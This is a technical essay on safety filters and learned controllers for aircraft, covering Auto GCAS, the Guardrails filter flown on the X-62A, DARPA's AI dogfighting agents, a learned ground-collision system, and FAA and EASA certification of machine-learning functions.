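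The agent received a reward of −1 for leaving the geofence and a smaller penalty, which the researchers varied, for opening the parachute. If the parachute always keeps the drone inside and its penalty is 0.1, the best policy opens it when the probability of leaving exceeds 10%. The size of the penalty therefore sets the trade-off between risking an exit and opening the parachute, much as a penalty set the trade-off for the Cranfield agent.

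Ordinary exploration failed because the parachute cannot be closed once it opens. Suppose the agent takes a random action in 1% of steps, and half of these actions open the parachute. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of finishing with the parachute closed is 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, so the agent would have almost no completed flights to learn from. In the first experiments, it opened the parachute every time. The researchers solved this by starting the agent from flights controlled by a simple rule that opened the parachute within a set distance of the fence.

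The simulator had more than 250 variables, but the agent used only nine: the drone's distance to the fence in three directions, its speed in three directions, two wind speeds, and whether the parachute was open. It estimated the value of each action as a weighted sum of these numbers. Lazarus and colleagues chose this form over a neural network because engineers can inspect the weights and verify the switch more easily.

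At every setting compared, the learned switch was better than the distance rule at balancing staying inside the fence against avoiding unnecessary parachute openings. The distance rule responds the same way to a drone flying along the fence as to one flying straight at it, whereas the learned switch can take speed and wind into account. But there is no proof that the learned switch will act in time, and predicting a collision with an intruder is harder than predicting a fence crossing because the intruder moves.

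### What the guarantee needs

A barrier function guarantees safety only if its model of the aircraft is right. In the head-on example, the ownship can start its turn when the intruder is 3,930 feet away and still pass at 500 feet. If it turns at 2.5 degrees per second instead of the modeled 3, it will pass at about 420 feet, which is an NMAC if the aircraft are at similar altitudes. A designer can assume a slower turn, but the filter will then intervene earlier and more often.

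An aircraft could also leave the safe set between checks if the checks are too infrequent. Squires and colleagues mention an earlier simulation that used the continuous form of the barrier condition and had to run 200 times a second to avoid collisions.

The model must also include the intruder. Choi and colleagues' cooperative filter assumes that both aircraft run it. Their other version assumes that the intruder makes the worst possible manoeuvres, but this leaves a smaller safe set, so the aircraft must start avoiding each other earlier.

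The sensors must detect the intruder before h reaches zero. A sensor range of 3,500 feet is too short in the head-on example, because the aircraft is already outside the safe set when the intruder appears. If the intruder flies at 400 feet per second instead of 200, the required range grows from 3,930 to about 5,900 feet. *Safety With Limited Range Sensing Constraints For Fixed Wing Aircraft* (2020) constructs a barrier function that accounts for the sensor's range and tests it with twenty simulated aircraft.

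Finally, the agent must always have a safe action, and checking one step ahead cannot establish this. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (Rastgoftar, 2026) calculates the safe actions on a grid of states before the agent starts to learn. The calculation removes every action that breaks a physical limit, then every state that has no actions left, then every action that leads to one of those states. It repeats this until nothing more needs removing. Every remaining state then has an action that leads to a remaining state, so an agent that uses only these actions can continue safely.

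This guarantee applies to the grid points, but a real aircraft's state lies between them. With several aircraft, as in Choi and colleagues' problem, the grid becomes far too large. A filter that instead protects each pair separately can still reach a state in which every available action brings the ownship too close to one of the intruders.

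## Learned controllers and safety filters on real aircraft

Most of the overrides described so far ran only in simulation, and the rest flew on small quadrotors. Full-size aircraft have carried similar systems. Since 2014, software on American F-16 fighters has taken control from pilots who were about to hit the ground. A modified F-16 in California has flown with a safety filter based on control barrier functions, and with agents trained by machine learning.

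### Auto GCAS: pulling up at the last safe moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, says on its web page *Auto GCAS* that such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The pilot may be disoriented, too busy to notice the danger, or unconscious after a hard turn.

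Shapiro explains how the system works in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's magazine. It predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares the path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 g and then hands control back. The pilot can override it at any time.

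The system has to know how much height the recovery will take. For a dive at angle γ and constant speed V, a pull-up at n times the acceleration of gravity loses

height = (V²/g) × ln[ (n − cos γ) / (n − 1) ]

An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 800 feet per second loses about 650 feet during a 5-g pull-up. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 400 feet, so the system can wait until the aircraft is about 1,050 feet above flat ground, plus a margin for errors. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the system must act at about 3,000 feet. The earlier barrier function based on the closest pass uses the same principle.

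The system waits because its designers put preventing collisions last among three requirements. The first, according to Shapiro, is "do no harm", meaning the system must not lose control of the aircraft or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot. The second is "do not interfere". Fighter pilots fly low and in close formation and attack ground targets, and a system that pulled up early would make this impossible.

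### The service record

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) finished testing Auto GCAS in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate below about 0.18% with 95% confidence, assuming the pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies.

Shapiro describes a rescue that happened in service. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from death when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, could only call to him over the radio.

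The official count of such rescues has risen slowly. AFRL reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, with the most recent rescue in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports that Israel will install the system, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will too.

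These rescues are strong evidence that the system works, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered the aircraft without it. But the count does not cover crashes that the system failed to prevent, unnecessary pull-ups or flying hours. In 2003, Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that flying hours were also missing from the accident data that had led the Air Force to halt the programme in the 1990s. He collected them himself, and his results persuaded the Air Force to install the system. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain. That would be equivalent to a risk ratio of 0.02, but the number of rescues alone cannot confirm it.

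Auto GCAS contains no learned component, and avoiding the ground is easier than avoiding other aircraft because terrain is fixed and mapped. Lockheed Martin and the US government have also developed Auto ACAS, a system separate from ACAS X, to prevent mid-air collisions between fighters, and Auto ICAS, which combines Auto GCAS and Auto ACAS.

### Guardrails: sharing control with the pilot

Unlike Auto GCAS, which takes over completely, the Guardrails filter takes over gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. They tested it in September 2024 on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School has modified so that experimental software can fly it. They believe it was the first filter based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft.

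The designer supplies a backup manoeuvre and, for each limit, a function h, such as altitude minus the permitted minimum. For these flights, the backup was a level turn through 180 degrees, in whichever direction was shorter. This takes the aircraft away from a boundary on the map without changing its altitude.

The computer repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft started the backup turn immediately and continued it for T seconds. It then calculates

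H = min( smallest h during the predicted turn, h_b at the end )

where h_b is non-negative if the aircraft has completed the turn. If H is at least zero, the aircraft can still turn away without breaking any limit. The states where this holds form the predicted safe set. The prediction adapts to the aircraft's current speed and direction, so nobody has to calculate the whole set in advance, which would be impractical for a model with eight state variables.

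The steepness of the turn affects the size of this set. The radius of a level turn is V²/(g tan φ), where φ is the bank angle. An aircraft flying at 400 knots towards a boundary needs about 8,200 feet to turn away with 60 degrees of bank, but only 3,800 feet with 75 degrees, not counting the time it takes to roll. A steeper turn lets the pilot get closer before the filter acts, but it also subjects the pilot to a greater load. The load in g is 1/cos φ, which is 2 g at 60 degrees and 3.9 g at 75.

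Instead of searching for the safe action nearest to the pilot's, Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−β max(0, H))

The constant β sets how sharply control shifts from the pilot to the backup. Suppose β is 2, the pilot requests 0.5 g and the backup commands 2 g. When H is 1.5, λ is 0.05 and the aircraft receives a command close to the pilot's request. When H is 0.5, λ is 0.37 and the command is 1.05 g. When H is 0, λ is 1 and the backup has full control, so the aircraft cannot leave the safe set if the model is right. This calculation is much quicker than the usual optimisation, which requires working out how H changes with every state variable.

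### Fourteen scenarios in five flights

The test pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. The table summarises the main tests.

| Limits | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The command stayed within limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Flew against the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed within limits but oscillated near them |
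| A boundary on the map (geofence) | Flew straight at it, then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards it | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |
| Geofence, altitude floor and load together | Tried repeatedly to break the limits over ten minutes | The geofence and floor held, with slight excesses of load |

In one of the combined tests, the filter banked the jet to 75 degrees to keep it parallel to the geofence. A level turn at that angle takes 3.9 g, so the jet was using nearly all of the 4 g allowed. The pilot later turned hard towards the geofence from the other side while descending to the floor. Guardrails let him pull up, but only at 4 g.

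Singletary and colleagues report success in all fourteen scenarios, although the measured loads slightly exceeded their limits. They attribute the excess to their model, which treats the aircraft's response to a command as a simple delay, whereas the real response is more complicated and can overshoot. A lower limit on the command could have prevented this. An excess of a fraction of a g is harmless here, but it shows that a safety guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the aircraft.

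The oscillation near the altitude limits came from the blending. As the aircraft approached the floor, the filter pushed it up and then returned control to the pilot, who pushed it down again. A sharper λ would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control. The filter also began to act further from the floor than necessary. In some tests the aircraft rapidly lost speed, which none of the limits covered. A filter enforces only the limits its designer has written into h, so the team suggests adding limits on pitch and on the wing's angle to the airflow.

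Fourteen successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. They are stronger evidence than fourteen ordinary flights would be, because the pilot was trying to make the filter fail. However, the filter supervised a human pilot rather than a learned agent every time, and it enforced limits on load, altitude and position, not separation from another aircraft.

### From a geofence to an intruder

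Singletary and colleagues suggest extending Guardrails to collision avoidance by replacing the level turn with an evasive manoeuvre and including the distance to the other aircraft in h. Unlike a geofence, an intruder can move during the manoeuvre, so the guarantee would also depend on an assumption about the intruder's path.

Blending may also work less well for avoiding an intruder than for respecting a geofence. Suppose an intruder approaches head-on, the pilot starts turning right at 3 degrees per second, and the backup turns left at the same rate. When λ is 0.5, the two commands cancel and the ownship flies straight at the intruder, although either turn alone would have avoided it. The guarantee still holds in theory, because λ reaches 1 while the left turn can still succeed, but by then the aircraft has wasted its margin. The designers could avoid this by having the backup turn the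 same way as the pilot, or by switching completely to the backup, as Auto GCAS does.

Complete switching may also be better if the filter supervises an agent during training, as the experiments by Hamilton and colleagues suggest.

### Machine-learning agents on the X-62A

Learned agents had already flown the same aircraft against another jet. DARPA, the American military's research agency, trained them for dogfights in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the agents went from controlling simulated F-16s to the X-62A in under three years. Developers loaded them onto the aircraft in December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first within-visual-range combat tests between an F-16 flown by AI and one flown by a human.

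The Air Force introduced the risk in stages. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, reports that the agents flew defensive manoeuvres before nose-to-nose attacks. The aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. That distance is four times the usual horizontal distance for an NMAC, but at that speed it is covered in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot would have had almost no time to correct an agent that turned the wrong way.

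Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that two pilots were on board for safety. According to The Washington Times (2024), DARPA said that the pilots never used the switch to take control during the dogfights. Flying adds that the agents followed all the training rules. These results are encouraging for learned control near another aircraft, but dogfighting differs from collision avoidance because the agent has to stay close enough to its opponent to reach a firing position. The opponent in these tests was also a trained pilot who knew about the experiment and could avoid a collision himself.

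Engineers also retrained the agents daily, updated the flight control laws overnight and reprogrammed the aircraft to fly the next morning. Over 21 flights they made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, or about 4,800 per flight. This schedule leaves no time for a new closed-loop proof, like those attempted for ACAS Xu, before each flight. Safety therefore had to come mainly from outside the agents, through the gradual increase in difficulty, the training rules, the pilots and the aircraft itself. In *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program*, Kohler refers to the aircraft's 30 years of proven onboard safety protections.

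This arrangement lets engineers test an agent that nobody has proved safe, but the tests provide less evidence about the final agent. The policy can change from one day to the next, so a flight in which the pilot did not have to intervene is direct evidence only about the version flown that day. Before an agent could fly without a pilot, engineers would have to freeze it and collect enough evidence on that version.

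### The 2026 flights

In 2024, the X-62A, again under AI control, carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*, 2024). By April 2026, the agents had begun to use data from a real sensor. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. An infrared sensor tracked the jet, and an agent used the data to fly the X-62A into position. Integration and ground testing took three months.

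New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that such experiments usually rely on simulated sensor data, and sometimes on a virtual target. Real measurements are noisy and incomplete, unlike the perfect ones the Cranfield agent received. The intercepts are evidence that a learned agent can fly relative to another aircraft using real measurements. Lockheed Martin's announcement gives neither the number of attempts nor the distances between the aircraft, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

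A second set of flights that month tested an agent from an outside developer. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* that the flights also tested "enhanced safety rules" to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by the user. These rules have a similar purpose to Guardrails, but Kohler does not explain how they work or whether they cover separation from other aircraft. D'Urso (2026) notes in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* that the Air Force announced both sets of flights only on 4 August. The next upgrade will add a radar and more computing power. New Atlas reports that all the test flights still carry a safety pilot.

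### Learning during the flight itself

The published descriptions of the X-62A tests cover changes that engineers made on the ground between flights. Researchers at TU Delft and DLR, the German aerospace research centre, have flown a Cessna Citation business jet with a controller that kept learning in the air. Its task was to control the aircraft's motion, not to avoid traffic.

Flight control is much better suited to learning in the air. Each control movement produces a measurable response within a fraction of a second, so the controller can collect thousands of useful examples in a few minutes of normal flight. A slightly wrong command usually causes only a small deviation, which the next command can correct. Limiting the size of commands can therefore keep the aircraft safe while still allowing the controller to learn.

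A collision avoidance agent that learned in flight would have to learn from encounters, which are rare. Even at Boston's high rate of one TCAS advisory per 116 flight hours, an aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would have only about 26, probably none of them a near mid-air collision (NMAC). Limiting the size of the agent's commands would not make learning much safer, because even a small turn can be fatal if it is in the wrong direction, and avoiding a collision may require a large one. The success of a controller that learns to handle an aircraft in flight is therefore a weak argument for letting a collision avoidance policy learn in flight.

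### A learned ground collision avoidance system for the Hürjet

In all these examples, a conventional system protects the aircraft from a pilot or an agent. In *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026) at Turkish Aerospace instead trained an agent to do the protecting, taking on the job of Auto GCAS on the Hürjet, the company's jet trainer. The agent has flown only in simulation.

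The agent controls the ailerons and elevator, which roll and pitch the aircraft. It receives data on the aircraft's motion and a 16 × 16 grid of distances to the terrain ahead. A program calculates these distances from a stored terrain map, and they resemble the data from a lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Three further points cover the ground beneath the aircraft.

The engineers chose this grid by experiment. An agent given only the distance straight ahead could detect a mountain but not a way around it. A grid of 3 × 5 points worked better, and a 5 × 5 grid was not significantly better than that. Because 256 distances would be too many for the learning algorithm to handle directly, they added a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, to condense the grid into fewer numbers. A version with a memory of earlier grids performed worse than they had hoped.

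The agent learned by soft actor-critic, an algorithm that Hamilton and colleagues also tested. To find starting points for training, a program searched for attitudes from which the aircraft would hit terrain 750 to 2,000 metres away, which is 3.75 to 10 seconds before impact at 200 metres per second. The program varied pitch and roll from 0 to −90 degrees in steps of 6 degrees and heading in steps of 1 degree, which allows up to 92,160 attitudes at each location. This range includes banks in only one direction and no inverted flight, so a disoriented pilot could easily leave the aircraft in an attitude that the agent had never started from.

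The reward prioritizes avoiding terrain over flying level. Whenever the simulated lidar detects a possible collision within 10 seconds, the agent earns nothing for level flight. The penalty for a crash is 250 points, which is also the most the agent can earn for a perfect performance. Suppose that maximum applies to a whole episode, and that a cautious escape always earns 240 points while a smoother one earns 250 unless it crashes, which happens with probability p. The smoother escape then has an expected reward of 250 − 500p, so the agent prefers it whenever p is below 2%.

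The agent loses 250 points for pushing the aircraft below −2 g, the same as for crashing, so it has no reason to prefer breaking that limit to crashing. Auto GCAS, by contrast, ranks staying within the limits of the aircraft and pilot above preventing a collision. The agent's reward also has no equivalent of "do not interfere". A system in service would need a rule for when to take control from the pilot, and taking over whenever a collision was possible within 10 seconds would make low flying very difficult.

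Sevgili and colleagues conclude that AI significantly improves ground collision avoidance, but they report no success rate and no comparison with a conventional system. Their evidence is graphs of a recovery, a demonstration video and favourable opinions from experts at the company. Lockheed Martin's Auto GCAS went through 1,670 pull-ups on a real aircraft before it entered service. A simulator could easily run that many recoveries with the Hürjet agent, and running Auto GCAS from the same starting points would show whether learning helps.

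### What protects against errors in the protector

An error in the Hürjet agent would be especially dangerous because the agent acts when every other protection has failed. Auto GCAS lets the pilot override it, but an unconscious pilot can't do that, and an autonomous aircraft would have no pilot.

Verifying the network would be extremely difficult. The small ACAS Xu networks had only five inputs each, and Bak and Tran could check them only by rounding those inputs. If each of the 256 distances could take just two values, there would be 2²⁵⁶ combinations, or about 10⁷⁷. Most of these match no real landscape, though, and the terrain map is finite, so engineers could simulate recoveries from a very large number of states over the actual terrain. This would provide good statistical evidence but no proof.

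They could also add a safety filter with a conventional pull-up as its backup. The guarantee would then depend on the pull-up and the map, not on the network.

A backup that always acts while a straight pull-up is still possible removes much of the reason for using a network. A learned system is most useful where a pull-up fails, for example in a narrow valley where the aircraft can escape only by turning, but with this backup the aircraft never needs such escapes. If designers let the network continue past the last point where a pull-up works, it can act later and interfere less with the pilot, but then nothing can correct its mistakes. Designers could add a few fixed turns to the backup to protect the aircraft in some of these valleys without relying on the network.

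The backup should also have its own source of information. The agent's simulated lidar and a conventional pull-up would both depend on the terrain map and the aircraft's estimated position. If that position is wrong by 300 feet, the calculated height above a 45-degree slope is wrong by up to 300 feet, and both systems will have the same error. A radar altimeter could reveal the error because it measures the actual height above the ground, but it cannot detect a cliff ahead.

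For a learned system that avoids other aircraft, the backup could be a fixed evasive turn or the existing ACAS Xu table. Either would be a weaker safeguard than a pull-up over mapped terrain, because the intruder can turn after the backup has started.

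## European and American certification rules for learned aircraft functions

The agents on the X-62A fly in a military test programme with safety pilots on board. Before a civil aircraft can use a learned function in ordinary service, the FAA in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe has to approve it based on the developer's evidence. Both agencies approve software by methods designed for programs that people write line by line, and both are still working out what to require when the behaviour comes from training.

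### Hazard classes and software levels

To get a function approved, engineers first list its possible failures and class each by its effect. The table shows the classes for large aeroplanes in simplified form.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | Serious injuries or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million | B |
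| Major | Much heavier workload, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | Slightly heavier workload | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Failure probabilities suit hardware, which breaks at random and at rates engineers can measure. A program with an error gives the same wrong answer whenever the same inputs occur. Testing also could not show that software meets the limit for catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, that would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 40 years of flying by all the world's jets. Regulators therefore ask software developers to follow a set process rather than prove a failure probability. The process is stricter when the possible effect of an error is worse, and level A is the strictest. The usual standards are ARP4754A for the whole system and DO-178C for its software.

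DO-178C relies on reviewers being able to trace each requirement to code and tests, and each line of code back to a requirement. For example, if one requirement for TCAS is to give no resolution advisories below 1,000 feet, a programmer writes a condition that compares the altitude with 1,000, and a tester tries 990 and 1,010 feet. The developer must remove or justify any line of code that can't be traced to a requirement.

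At level C, the tests must also run every statement in the code. Level B adds that every decision must come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the program suppresses advisories when the aircraft is low or the altimeter has failed, this takes three tests, one with neither condition true and one with each condition true alone.

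### Why a trained network fits badly

A neural network can pass these coverage tests with only a few inputs, because its program is a short loop that multiplies, adds and applies the ReLU function. Those inputs can exercise every line and both outcomes of every decision, but this doesn't show what the network will advise in other encounters. That advice depends on the weights, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement.

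According to the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, existing practices do not consider how machine learning systems learn from data. EASA (2026), in a status paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, accepts that developers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements into smaller ones, because that behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process.

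Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, add that the two standards expect fixed phases with documents for each, whereas machine learning developers go back and forth between data, training and testing. Researchers have shown that some learned functions, such as a runway sign classifier, can fit the conventional process up to level C. Christensen and colleagues consider the standard methods insufficient above that level.

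Reinforcement learning makes certification even harder. An agent trained on rewards has no table of correct answers to be checked against, as the ACAS Xu networks do, and a penalty such as the Cranfield agent's −1,000 does not replace a written requirement.

### The FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI

The main American document is the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024 as Version I. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, not a rule that applicants can comply with. The FAA consulted EASA and the industry when writing it, according to AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). One of the roadmap's guiding principles is to use as much existing regulation as possible (FAA slides, 2024).

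Another principle is to distinguish learned AI, which is trained offline and stays static in service, from learning AI, which continues to change in service. JDA Solutions' *FAA’s ROADMAP for the unknowable AI future*, a consultancy's commentary, reproduces these definitions. The distinction doesn't depend on the training method, so the frozen policies described earlier count as learned AI even if they were trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

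For learned AI, the FAA expects developers to complete the safety assurance during design and validation. Monitoring then becomes part of the aircraft's continuing safety programme. A designer may record data in service and train an updated policy, but "each new version is subjected to safety assurance", a condition quoted by the news site Unmanned Airspace.

Assessing each version doesn't work for learning AI, because there would be too many. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to address the learning itself. It has no established method for this, and *Static vs. Dynamic* (flyingforaliving), an aviation newsletter, reports that the agency expects the subject to remain in a "discovery phase" for more than three years.

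### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA classifies AI systems by the role people play. Level 1 systems assist a person, as an advisory display for a remote pilot would. Level 2 systems can decide and act while a person oversees them, which would include an automatic manoeuvre that the remote pilot supervises. Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention, as an aircraft that avoids traffic by itself would.

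EASA has developed its guidance through a series of concept papers. The first covered Level 1 (Aviation Today, 2021), and Issue 2 added Level 2 in March 2024. EASA published Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, including operations with no human user present. The announcement does not mention systems that learn in service. Comments closed on 12 August, and in September EASA still called the document a proposed issue.

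EASA's concept papers are not law, but the agency can already apply them to a project through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design whose new features the existing rules don't cover.

EASA's guidance keeps a controlled development process but extends the classical V shape into a W to cover learning. In the V, developers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of larger and larger parts. The first half of the W ends with a trained model that the developer has verified, and the second covers building that model into the aircraft's hardware and software and verifying it there. As Christensen and colleagues summarise the objectives, the developer must quantify how well the model generalises to new data and show that it is stable across all its intended operating conditions, including rare ones.

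EASA began turning this guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the proposal as a response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and applies to supervised learning, which uses examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without known answers. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later.

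120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an unofficial summary for drone operators, lists online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic among the proposal's exclusions. If that is right, the proposal excludes an autonomous collision avoidance policy because it learned by reinforcement, it acts at Level 3 and its failure could destroy an aircraft. A policy that continued to learn would also be excluded as online learning.

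The consultation closed in February 2026. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* lists the FAA and Boeing among the members of the group that helped draft the text. Their involvement may keep European and American practice close. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular fields of aviation, but its September list of recent work includes only the first proposal.

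Industry standards usually supply the detail that rules leave out, as DO-178C does for software. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for aircraft equipment, have a joint group working on one for machine learning, which SAE numbers AS6983. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, lists the group among those EASA works with. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still described AS6983 as forthcoming, so developers cannot yet rely on it as they do on DO-178C.

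### Evidence for a policy trained in simulation

Suppose a company builds an uncrewed cargo aircraft that flies at 200 feet per second and turns at 3 degrees per second. A neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator and then frozen, chooses its avoidance manoeuvres without human supervision. The company would have to agree with the regulator, case by case, on what evidence to provide, but the published guidance indicates what a regulator would want.

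The company first has to define the operating conditions. EASA calls those for the learned part its operational design domain. They would include the speeds and types of intruder, the number of intruders at once, the altitudes, the weather and the sensor errors. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that this definition is central to EASA's approach but that developers get little guidance on how to write it.

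The definition has to agree with the aircraft's physical limits. In the head-on encounter described earlier, the ownship needs about 5,900 feet to avoid an intruder holding a straight course at 400 feet per second, so a sensor with a range of 6,000 feet is barely enough. If the company wants to include faster intruders, it needs a sensor with a longer range. The company must also explain what the aircraft will do if it meets something outside the definition, such as a glider without a transponder.

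EASA suggests that authorities ask how developers selected their data and whether it is representative. This policy's data came from a simulator, so the company has to answer those questions about the encounter model and the simulated aircraft and sensors. It could compare simulated turns with turns in flight tests. It could also test the policy on encounters from a separate model, which another team had built from different radar data, in case the agent had exploited faults in its own simulator.

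The reward has no counterpart in conventional software. The company should write its safety requirements separately, for example as a maximum risk ratio and a maximum rate of unnecessary manoeuvres, and test the policy against those rather than its reward. It should also explain each penalty and the trade-off it creates, and show that repeated training runs give similar policies, which they did not always do in Cone and colleagues' study. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) offers a method for organising such evidence into a safety argument, though its worked example is a wheeled vehicle that must reach a goal without colliding.

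A rough calculation shows how much testing the trained network needs to meet the catastrophic limit. Suppose the aircraft makes an avoidance manoeuvre once every 100 flight hours. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour then allows the policy to steer into an avoidable collision in at most one manoeuvre in 10 million. To show this by the rule of three, the company needs 30 million simulated manoeuvres without such a collision. A simulator can run that many, but the result depends on the accuracy of the encounter model. If one real intruder in a million behaves in a way that the model omits, and the policy always fails against it, the true rate will be ten times the limit without any of these collisions appearing in simulation.

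Developers can produce stronger evidence for a network that copies a table. Christensen and colleagues ran their networks on every grid point of simplified ACAS X tables and recorded the points where the network was wrong in a small second table. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. They call this a Safety Net. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries, and for turns, the network and small table together were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table.

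This guarantees that the system matches the table at every grid point, so the table can serve as the requirement. The guarantee does not cover states between grid points, and it cannot correct a mistake in the table. The full standardised tables are also up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the experiment. The company could not use this method for the cargo aircraft's policy, because that policy has no table to match. It would have to rely on simulation, on proofs for whatever part of the problem is small enough, and on checks that the network gives the same outputs on the aircraft's computer as it did after training.

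A company can test the assumptions in its encounter model by monitoring aircraft in service. A fleet of 200 aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year would make about 2,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year. If 5% of intruders in the model turn late, the company should see about 100 late turns a year. If it sees 150, the model is almost certainly wrong, and the company can correct it and retrain the avoidance function before a collision occurs. The same records cannot confirm the collision rate, because the fleet would take 15,000 years to make the 30 million manoeuvres needed.

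### What lapses if the policy keeps learning

If the company lets each aircraft adjust its network after every encounter, the evidence describing the finished policy is no longer useful, though some of the other evidence still is.

| Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Still limits where the aircraft may fly, but no longer describes everything the policy has learned from |
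| Simulator | Supports the first version; later versions also learn from real traffic |
| Reward | Needs new evidence, because it now changes behaviour in service |
| Trained network | Test results and proofs lapse at the first change that can affect an output |
| Monitoring in service | Still records traffic, but has no fixed policy with which to compare behaviour |

The reward could make an agent less safe. In the first example, holding level led to an NMAC with probability 0.02 and descending incurred a one-point penalty. An agent that tried holding level in ten such encounters would have an 82% chance of seeing no NMAC. If it saw none, it would have received ten rewards of 0 for holding level, compared with about −1 for each descent, and might learn to stop manoeuvring. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA on the general danger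 that learning systems may adapt in ways that weaken "their original safety profile".

If the 200 aircraft learned separately, the company would also have 200 policies to assess, and each would need 30 million simulated manoeuvres after every update. The company could instead collect the fleet's data, retrain one policy on the ground and install it only after it had passed the full assessment. The aircraft would then fly with a series of frozen policies, which is what the FAA allows for learned AI.

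### Whether a certified monitor can carry the safety case

Another option is to leave the network uncertified and certify a simple monitor that overrides it, as Guardrails did for a human pilot on the X-62A. *Conflict Detection, Resolution, and Collision Avoidance for Decentralized UAV Autonomy* (2026) lists runtime monitoring and fallback behaviour as certification-oriented practices. Engineers disagree about how far a safety case can rely on a monitor.

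A monitor can make an unsafe proposal harmless by stopping it. Suppose one in 1,000 of the network's proposals is dangerous and the monitor misses one in 10,000 of those. If the two errors are independent, the aircraft flies a dangerous manoeuvre once in 10 million proposals, which meets the limit calculated above. By the rule of three, the company could establish the network's error rate with 3,000 tests and the monitor's with 30,000, instead of running 30 million.

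Existing practice gives this argument some support. ARP4754A lets designers split protection against a catastrophic failure between independent parts, with one at level A and the other no lower than level C. Level C is also the highest level at which researchers have shown that learned functions can fit the conventional process. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the monitor can stop any dangerous proposal, the evidence for the monitor also remains valid when the network changes.

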